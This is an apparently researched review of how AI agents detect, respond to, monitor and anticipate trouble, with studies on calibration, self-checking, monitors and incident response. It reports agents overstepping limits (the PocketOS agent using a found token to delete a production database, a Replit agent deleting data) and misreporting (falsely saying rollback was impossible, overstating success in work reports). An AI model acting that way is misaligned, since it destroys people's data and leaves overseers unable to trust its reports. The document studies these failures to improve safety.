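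Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and executed code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one operated a web browser. The researchers gave them tasks designed to cause known kinds of harm, such as copying a sensitive file or opening a phishing email, and wrote the AIR rules by hand from each test set's list of hazards. They counted only the tasks in which an incident occurred, and people judged the incidents and the responses.

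In the simulated home, 143 of 250 tasks led to an incident. AIR detected all of them and remedied 92%. In the browser, 47 of 210 tasks led to an incident, and AIR detected 44 and remedied 43. The reported remediation rate of 98% counts only detected incidents, and the rate for all 47 is 91%. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks.

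The remediation results for the code agent leave out the hardest cases. The agent caused 567 incidents, and AIR detected 542 of them (96%). The researchers measured remediation in only 7 of the 25 risk categories, which had 122 incidents, and AIR remedied all of them. They treated the harm in the other 18 categories as irreversible, for example when the agent deleted a file or posted one online. In those categories, they counted AIR as successful if it wrote a rule to prevent the next incident. The rates above 90% are good evidence that AIR can handle incidents that someone foresaw and knew how to fix, but they are little evidence of how it would handle unexpected ones.

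Xiao and colleagues also tested the model without the written remedies. When it had to work out its own, the remediation rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser, and responses took about 30% longer.

A prepared response has to suit the fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) added automatic retries to the weakest of five agents, and the agent's success after timeouts rose from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. With out-of-date data, the agent still succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases in 10, whichever remedy they tried. Developers can also train a model to handle faults. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 project that trained agents on examples of tool errors and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

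### FIRE, an instruction at the right moment

*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) prepares responses for agents that haven't detected that they need one. In one of its tasks, an agent writes a small server program, confirms that it answers requests, and reports success. The server then shuts down when the agent's session ends, so the test finds no server running. A FIRE policy detects when an agent is about to finish this way and adds an instruction to its context window to relaunch the server outside the session and check it with a later command. Other policies block an action, such as opening a damaged database before copying it.

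Agarwal and Jain wrote the policies after running agents twice on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and looking for avoidable mistakes in the failed runs. They then froze the policies and ran a randomized comparison on 30 tasks, 14 of which the policies covered. On those 14, the agent passed 61% of attempts with the policies and 39% without. It passed 36% with a sham policy that interrupted at the same moments with generic advice, 39% with general instructions to verify the work, and 43% with instructions to reconsider it. The specific content of the policies' instructions made the difference, since interruptions and reminders to be careful did almost nothing. Kraishan likewise found that telling agents to check every tool result did not improve detection.

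The agent carried out the intended correction in 22 of the 24 attempts that Agarwal and Jain could classify automatically, but only 12 of those 22 passed.

The comparison is small, and the 25-point advantage over the sham has a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 points and a p-value of 0.061. Agarwal and Jain also took the tasks from the set they used to develop the policies, so the result doesn't show that the policies would work on new tasks. Both cofounded the company that develops the software. On 87 tasks, the share that the agent solved in both of two attempts rose for all three GPT-5.6 models they tried. For the strongest model, it rose from 64.4% to 73.6%, at 48% higher cost.

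### An improvised response that deleted a database

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, improvised a fix that deleted live customer data. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Instead of stopping to ask a person, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call removed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

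Botcrawl, a minor news site, adds that the agent had searched files outside its task, found an access token for Railway and used it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realized the token allowed this kind of access, but warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. PocketOS eventually recovered the data. People were partly at fault, since someone had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and Railway let one call delete the backups too.

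When the agent met an obstacle, it looked for something that would help and kept working toward its goal, which is much of what GitHub Next recommends. An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues shows why developers want this. Letting agents change file permissions raised DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery after a denial from 9.7% to 81.9%. The denial in that experiment served no purpose, but in a company it may be a safeguard, and the error message can look the same. A model that gets better at overcoming pointless obstacles may also get better at overcoming safeguards.

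An agent can also overlook a prepared response. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes.

### Findings for each step

**Recognizing trouble.** Agents usually recognize an error message but often miss wrong or incomplete data, and an outside check helps less with such data. When Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared answers with the tools' output, the rate of fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, partly because an answer based on half the rows still matches the rows the agent received.

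Agents can come up with their own response, but they are better at retrying than at finding a new route. A prepared remedy works better where someone foresaw the incident. Even background information helps. When Chen and colleagues gave a small model notes on which tools could replace others and how often recovery had worked, its success rate with broken tools rose from 20.1% to 36.9%.

Wider access lets a capable agent repair more, but also lets it do more damage. Most of these experiments score whether a repair worked, not whether the agent was authorized to make it, so they can't show how often an agent would do what the PocketOS agent did.

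With the code agent, AIR started only after an action was complete, then took about 7 seconds to identify an incident and another 11 to respond. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). To be useful, a response to an irreversible action must block or delay it before it runs.

**Knowing when to stop** is the step with the least evidence. Chen and colleagues built tasks with no remaining route, where the agent should hand over to a person, but excluded these tasks from their success scores because existing benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly. They also didn't reward stopping in training, to avoid teaching agents to quit too early. That worry is reasonable, but without the reward an agent gains nothing by stopping to ask, which is what PocketOS needed.

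## Can agents tell when they are near their limits?

To stop at the right moment, an agent has to detect that it is in trouble. Hollnagel describes monitoring as covering both a system's surroundings and its own performance. For the retailer's database agent, the surroundings include slow queries and failed payments. Monitoring its own performance means recognizing gaps in the model's knowledge, estimating how likely the agent is to finish, tracking its remaining budget, and checking whether its last step worked.

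A falling estimate of success could be a leading indicator that gives the agent time to act, if the estimate falls further in runs that will fail than in runs that will succeed.

### Calibration

Predictions are calibrated if events happen as often as the predictions imply. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks. It is well calibrated if it completes about 40 of them. If it completes only 20, or 40%, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

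An agent needs discrimination as well as calibration, which means it should give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to the ones it will fail. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks and predicts 40% for every task is calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help an engineer with time to check ten results decide which ten to pick. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

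### Guessing instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the AA-Omniscience test, which has 3,000 open questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The table shows results from October and November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

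| Model | Effort setting | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The settings differ, so the table is not a controlled comparison. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows, because a model can get a low rate by declining almost everything, including questions it could have answered. In an earlier round of Artificial Analysis results, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

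For example, a model that answers 67% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 16.5% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest gives wrong answers to 16%. A user would see wrong answers about equally often from both models, even though their guess rates are 50% and 20%.

Newer models do not always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher again, at 59%. An agent can often look up a missing fact, but only if it recognizes that the fact is missing. Even a model that is good at recognizing this may be poor at judging whether it can finish a long task.

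### Predicting success before, during and after a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as each model became familiar with its task. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

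In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 harder repairs and had other agents built on the same model estimate its chance of success. Some of these saw only the task, some saw part of the first agent's record, and some saw the finished patch (the set of code changes). The researchers told some of this last group to review the patch and others to look for bugs in it.

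| Model | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

The fall in confidence partway through a run was almost useless as a leading indicator of failure. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. An engineer who stopped every run in which confidence fell would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

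Seeing a finished patch seemed to make the forecasters more confident. In one task, a forecaster that saw only the request gave a 45% chance of success, because the worker might not know the exact name of a browser setting. One that saw the plausible-looking patch gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a coherent solution draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. The evidence for this is weak. Forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it for all three models, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

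These models are at least about a year old, so current ones may predict better. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on simpler one-step tasks fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but they found no such trend for the GPT or Llama models.

### Judging whether finished work is right

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. For each run, the researchers identified the agent's first complete solution, rebuilt it in a fresh environment and graded it, then compared the grade with the result of the agent's own checks.

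The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases without being told to. When a check failed, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was right only 51.5% of the time. For example, of every 100 first solutions from GPT-5.5, about 49 were right and 51 were wrong. About 45 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones passed its checks, so only about 64% of the 70 that passed were right.

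GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8%. A stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to find. The weaker model's higher detection rate therefore probably doesn't mean that it monitors itself better. GPT-5.5 repaired 75.5% of the errors it found, compared with 23.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Checks often miss errors because they test less than the agent later claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyzes false claims in agents' reports and classifies 69.3% of them as overstated success. In one case, an agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for some tables, the code exited before the step that ensured the indexes existed.

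Agents sometimes report that their work is going well without checking it. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, describes an agent that reported "Pipeline is in strong state" after changing code or launching a job. The agent's average score was about 17, compared with a baseline of 3,395.

An agent's claim to have finished is therefore weak evidence that it succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those declarations, respectively, were wrong.

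Some agents make the opposite mistake. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) covers agents that move around a simulated environment. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. In most of those 201, it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report reaching the goal in only four episodes.

Training can improve a model's ability to check its own work. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair a weaker model's solutions, then trained the weaker model on those demonstrations. After this training, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46.4% to 63.3%.

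### Estimating the remaining budget

An agent's capacity for maneuver depends partly on how many resources the rest of its task will need, which it can only estimate. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repair and warehouse management. They recorded complete runs, then replayed each run up to each of its turns. At each point, they asked the same model either to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

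In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In software repair, the true cost fell within Claude Opus 4.7's predicted range 30.3% of the time and within GPT-5.2 Instant's 44.3% of the time. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when an agent may have too little budget left for a proper handover.

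Even this late signal is worth using. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run the first time the model outputs "impossible" would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Training helped a small model predict whether it could finish the puzzle, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating how many tokens it would need remained difficult, and after further training its estimated ranges still missed the true number about half the time.

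Free space in the context window can also be misleading. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that a model's reasoning gets worse as its context grows, so the effective window is often much smaller than the hard limit. An agent with half its window empty could already be past the point where it reasons well.

Developers can give an agent gauges so that it doesn't have to estimate what it has used:

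- *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a note at every round with the number of tool calls used and remaining.
- *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) provides a dashboard that lists each block of the context, its approximate size and the remaining budget.
- *ContextBudget* (2026) holds back a new tool result, tells the agent how much room would remain after loading it, and lets the agent condense older material first.

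ContextBudget's warning is a leading indicator because it arrives before the result takes up the space. But all three gauges count tokens or tool calls, and none measures whether the model's reasoning has begun to degrade.

### When agents ask for help

An agent acts on its monitoring when it asks for help. Suppose a failed task takes up 60 minutes of an engineer's time, a question takes up 6 minutes, and the answer would prevent the failure. The agent should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. If its real chance of failing is 40% but it estimates 5%, it will apply this rule correctly and still not ask, because its estimate is wrong.

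Barkan and colleagues found this pattern by offering models a series of nine coding contracts. A model gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could decline any contract. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts. Its profits rose, mainly because it accepted fewer contracts rather than because it got better at choosing them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

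Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data from 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also paused more often than people interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

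This is encouraging, but not every pause comes from self-monitoring. The most common reason for pausing (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, and lacking those would stop even an agent that monitored itself poorly. When people interrupted, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent perhaps should have asked first. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments or may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

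Counting an agent's pauses doesn't show whether they were well timed. To test that, researchers would need tasks in which they know when the agent lacks something, and a score that penalizes both missed and unnecessary questions. The contract experiment comes close, since a model loses money if it accepts work it can't do and misses out on money if it declines work it can do. But the model only chooses whether to accept or decline at the start, while a working agent also has to decide when to ask, whom to ask and what to tell them.

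### Can a separate monitor make up for weak self-monitoring?

If an agent monitors itself poorly, a developer can have another system do it. A separate monitor can use its whole context window for checking, and it may have access to evidence that the agent lacks. For example, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that simple statistical probes can predict a model's success on mathematics and coding problems from its internal activity before it starts writing. A developer with access to that activity might get a better warning than from the model's stated confidence. The paper tests single problems, though, and a long task may go wrong for reasons that appear only later.

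A monitor that only reads the worker's output is less promising. The forecasters in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were separate monitors, and they were overconfident too. Telling them to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, so its calibration improved but it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad patches, but there were so few tasks that the difference could be due to chance.

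A monitor from another developer isn't necessarily stricter than a model judging its own work. In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT gave Gemini's patches an average 51% chance of success and its own 74%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. When all three models forecast success before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, so a majority vote would not have revealed these errors.

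A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Luo and colleagues' agents missed about 39% of their wrong solutions. If a second monitor also missed 39%, but independently, the two together would miss 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%. If it missed exactly the same errors, they would still miss 39%. Two models trained on similar text and reading the same record would probably miss somewhere between 15% and 39%.

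A supervising agent can also pass on an error without checking it. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from agents it supervises to users "without verifying them".

New evidence may help detect an agent's failures more than a second model would. In one of the altered browser tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, and the researchers forged a success message in reply. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order. A second model reading the same record would see the same forged message, even if it had been trained very differently. A simple program could detect the failure by looking up the order's status.

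## Can agents anticipate trouble?

Monitoring can only detect trouble that has left a trace. The retailer's database agent can monitor query times because someone decided that slow queries matter. Anticipation deals with developments that have no indicator yet, such as a supplier that might start reusing old product numbers next year. Once somebody has thought of that problem, a programmer can add a check for repeated numbers so that monitoring can detect it.

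To anticipate trouble, an agent has to predict the effects of its next action, predict events in the world, and prepare for both. It may do one of these well and fail at another. For example, it could correctly forecast a power cut and still start a six-hour job without saving its progress.

### Predicting the effects of the next action

Defending a computer network after a break-in requires this kind of prediction, because each response changes what the attacker can do and what evidence survives. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an incident-response agent around a small, 14-billion-parameter model. They track recovery with six yes-or-no conditions: whether the defenders have contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service. All six start at "no", and the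 incident is over when all are "yes".

The researchers first trained the model on 50,000 questions and answers about incidents. During an incident, the agent then works in a loop:

1. It reads the system logs and security alerts and guesses the attacker's tactics.
2. It estimates which of the six conditions already hold.
3. It proposes three responses, such as disconnecting a server.
4. For each response, it predicts the next state and the next alerts, then simulates the rest of the recovery three times.
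5. It averages the simulated recovery times and carries out the response with the shortest average.
6. It compares the new alerts with the ones it predicted. If they differ substantially, a larger model, GPT-5.2, picks more likely tactics from a list, and the agent plans again from step 2.

Suppose the simulations for "wipe the server" take 6, 7 and 8 units of time, and those for "copy the disk, then wipe" take 5, 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and about 5.3, so the agent copies the disk first. If the agent assumed that the attacker was only scanning the network, but the next alert is for a trojan, the failed prediction is evidence against that assumption.

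Gao and colleagues tested the agent on logs from four public datasets (CTU-Malware-2014, CIC-IDS-2017, AIT-IDS-V2-2022 and CSLE-IDS-2024), which cover ransomware, denial-of-service attacks, multi-stage intrusions and software exploits. The agent recovered up to 23% faster than DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and its recoveries failed about as often.

"Faster" here means in fewer steps. Each action added a penalty of one point, a superfluous action added one more, and a failed recovery added 20. GPT-5.2 labelled the superfluous actions, although it had also helped the agent revise its guesses. The score leaves out planning time, which averaged 20 minutes for a five-action plan.

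The agent predicted the recovery state exactly 98% of the time. But its instructions allow a condition to change only from "no" to "yes", so the simulation can't represent a response that undoes earlier progress, such as reconnecting a server that is still infected. This is a serious omission because harmful side effects are among the most important things to foresee.

Revising the guess about the attacker improved performance only modestly, while removing either the training or the simulations reduced it much more. Gao and colleagues suspect that the test incidents were too short for revision to matter, since most needed only about five actions.

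### Filtering out invented actions

A model can also propose a response that sounds right but achieves nothing. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, a paper by Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, defines a hallucinated action as one that leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. Their method also generates three candidate actions, simulates each one three times and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery. Before planning, it looks up current threat information so that the model can deal with vulnerabilities discovered after its training. Unlike the agent that Gao and colleagues built, the method doesn't revise its guess about the attack when new alerts contradict that guess.

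Generating several candidates helps because at least one of them may be useful. If each has a 50% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that all three are is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The simulations then have to pick out a useful one. Hammar and colleagues prove that they will if

δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest amount of time that a useful action saves, and η measures the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2. J is the longest expected recovery time in reality, and J′ is the longest according to the model. If both are 10 steps and a useful action saves at least one step, η must be below 1 ÷ (2 × 10 × 11), or about 0.0045, so the model's predictions would have to be almost perfect for the guarantee to apply.

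The filter can still work when the guarantee doesn't apply, and the experiments are better evidence that the filter works. On 25 incidents from the same four datasets, average recovery took 13.5 units, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.3 for o3. The reported improvement of "up to 22%" is relative to o3, and the improvement over Gemini is 17%. Without the simulations, the average rose to 20.9. Hammar and colleagues still want people to oversee critical decisions.

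The results of the two studies show that a model can choose better actions by simulating the consequences first, even when the same model both proposes the actions and predicts their results. The comparison models in both studies date from 2025, so the results don't show that a small specialized agent would beat the best models of late 2026.

A model that misunderstands the network will make the same mistake when it proposes a plan and when it simulates the result. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a framework that bases both attack inference and recovery planning on a digital twin, a working copy of the network. A bad plan can then fail on the copy before it reaches the real network, as long as the two are alike in the ways that affect the plan.

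### Predicting events in the world

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The newest results come from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professionals compete with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

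| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024. This weakens the comparison but doesn't affect the Metaculus results, because the professionals and bots there answered the same questions in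 the same season.

These systems are more elaborate than ordinary agents. The leading ForecastBench entry, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

The tests also leave out much of what anticipation requires, because someone else has already decided what is worth thinking about. One spring question from Metaculus, for example, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Nobody writes such questions for the retailer's agent, which would have to think of the supplier's product numbers by itself.

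Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions also receive the current market price, which already combines other people's predictions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that no entrant reliably beat that price, and neither did the superforecasters' median. A retailer's agent predicting its supplier's behavior has no market price to start from.

Short questions also favor the assumption that little will change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The advice is sensible for most questions, but an organization needs anticipation most when the status quo is about to end. Forecasters have done badly at predicting one such change, the progress of AI. Alexander writes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, after top human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance that summer. *Artificial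 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether good calibration extends to vaguer questions about the distant future.

To decide what to do, an agent also needs conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to Friday's sales if it runs the clean-up job on Thursday night. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the institute is preparing a new measurement. It is also using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They could do the same with an agent in a simulated workplace.

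### From foreseeing a risk to preparing for it

There is little evidence on whether agents prepare for trouble without being told to. The closest study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures whether they avoid dangerous actions. It tested models in three ways on the same 328 situations. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and an agent deletes files without checking whether they are important.

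| Test | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Says that a summary of the action describes a risk | Over 98% |
| Recognizes the risk in a full record of the agent's actions | 60–88% |
| Acts safely when given the task | 5–26% |

The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. Every situation was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. Tang and colleagues also built the situations from runs in which agents had already acted dangerously, which made the third test unusually hard. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

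Adding safety instructions raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of safe action from 15.6% to 69.2%. The model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. The rate reached 78.1% when a checker built on the same model reviewed each proposed action.

Avoiding a dangerous action is different from preparing for one that the task requires. An agent that has to merge duplicate customer records can't avoid changing them, but it can copy them first, save enough of its budget to repair a mistake, and leave the steps it can't undo until last. The FIRE rule against opening a damaged database before copying it came from a study of failed runs, so at least one agent probably opened one without copying it first.

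Having a copy doesn't always make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. If the merged records trigger emails to customers, restoring a backup won't recall them. Restoring can also do damage. In tests on text files, restoring a whole snapshot erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's change. A retailer that restored last night's order table would lose this morning's orders in the same way.

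Judging which actions are reversible is also difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft. In their system, the software around the agent has to make the backup. *POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out a recovery sequence before anyone approves an action. Such systems can make an agent safer, but they don't show that the model would have prepared for trouble by itself.

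### An experiment on unprompted preparation

Researchers could directly measure the gap between foreseeing trouble and preparing for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) provides simulated tasks they could start from, such as arranging travel. Each task has 12 to 15 steps, and each tool is labeled by how reversible its effects are. For each task, researchers would ask one copy of the model what could go wrong and what it would do beforehand, without having it carry out the task. A second copy would carry out the task with no mention of risk, and a third would do so with a one-line reminder to prepare for problems.

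The researchers would then check whether the agent made a copy before its first change, whether the copy actually restores the data, how much budget remained when trouble came, and whether the irreversible steps came last. The results for backups on 100 tasks might look like this invented example:

| | Made a working backup unasked | Made no working backup |
|---|---|---|
| Named the risk when asked | 34 | 51 |
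| Did not name the risk | 3 | 12 |

The model named the risk on 85 tasks and prepared for it on 34 of those, or 40%. If the reminder raised that share to 90%, developers could prevent most of the failures to prepare with a line of instructions. If the share hardly changed, the model would probably need training, or software that makes the backup for it.

The test also needs tasks on which preparing wastes time, or an agent that copies everything would get a perfect score. Suppose a backup takes 2 minutes and the chance of losing the data is 5%. If recreating the data would take 300 minutes, the expected loss is 15 minutes and the backup is worthwhile. If it would take 10 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute and the agent should skip the backup. The agent should also have only ordinary file commands, because a tool named "create backup" would be a reminder to make one.

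## Can an agent learn from its own near-misses?

People who have nearly lost a database often back up the next one before changing it. A language model agent doesn't form habits this way by default, because each episode starts with the same weights and no record of earlier episodes.

Within an episode, an agent can adapt as long as the relevant text is still in its context window. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a note tool that lets the agent save corrections and precautions, which remain available after the software has summarized older parts of the record. But these notes belong to one task and session, so they don't carry over to later episodes.

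Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, measured how much agents improve when their experience does carry over. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately odd. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A model can't know such rules from its training, so a rising score suggests it learned them by playing. Each agent played each game five or ten times in a row. Without memory of earlier rounds, Kimi K3 scored 0.3 points higher in its last rounds than in its first, and Claude Opus 5 scored 5.1 points lower. When the researchers added complete records of earlier rounds to the prompt, the scores rose by 16.9 and 11.4 points.

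### From Reflexion to playbooks

Complete records are long and full of irrelevant detail, so most methods turn them into short lessons. An early example is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. After an attempt, the model writes a few sentences about what went wrong and what to try next, and the software adds them to the prompt for the next attempt. In tests reported in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), Reflexion raised average success from about 41% to 53% across three open-weight models and three sets of tasks. Its main weakness, according to *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), is that, like similar methods, it builds its context for a single interaction and doesn't accumulate knowledge over the long term.

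Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, built a store of lessons that an agent can use on new tasks. It works in a loop:

1. The software finds past tasks that resemble the new one and adds their lessons to the model's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. The model writes new lessons, which are strategies if the attempt succeeded and warnings if it failed, and the software adds them to the store.

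Giving agents lessons from their own past successes and failures raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%. On WebArena's shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%. The judge that labeled runs as successes or failures was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

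*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) keeps lessons in a "playbook" of separate entries. One copy of the model attempts tasks, a second extracts lessons, and a third turns them into new entries, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. Keeping entries separate prevents "context collapse", which occurred under an earlier method where a model rewrote all its notes at every step. In one step, the model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

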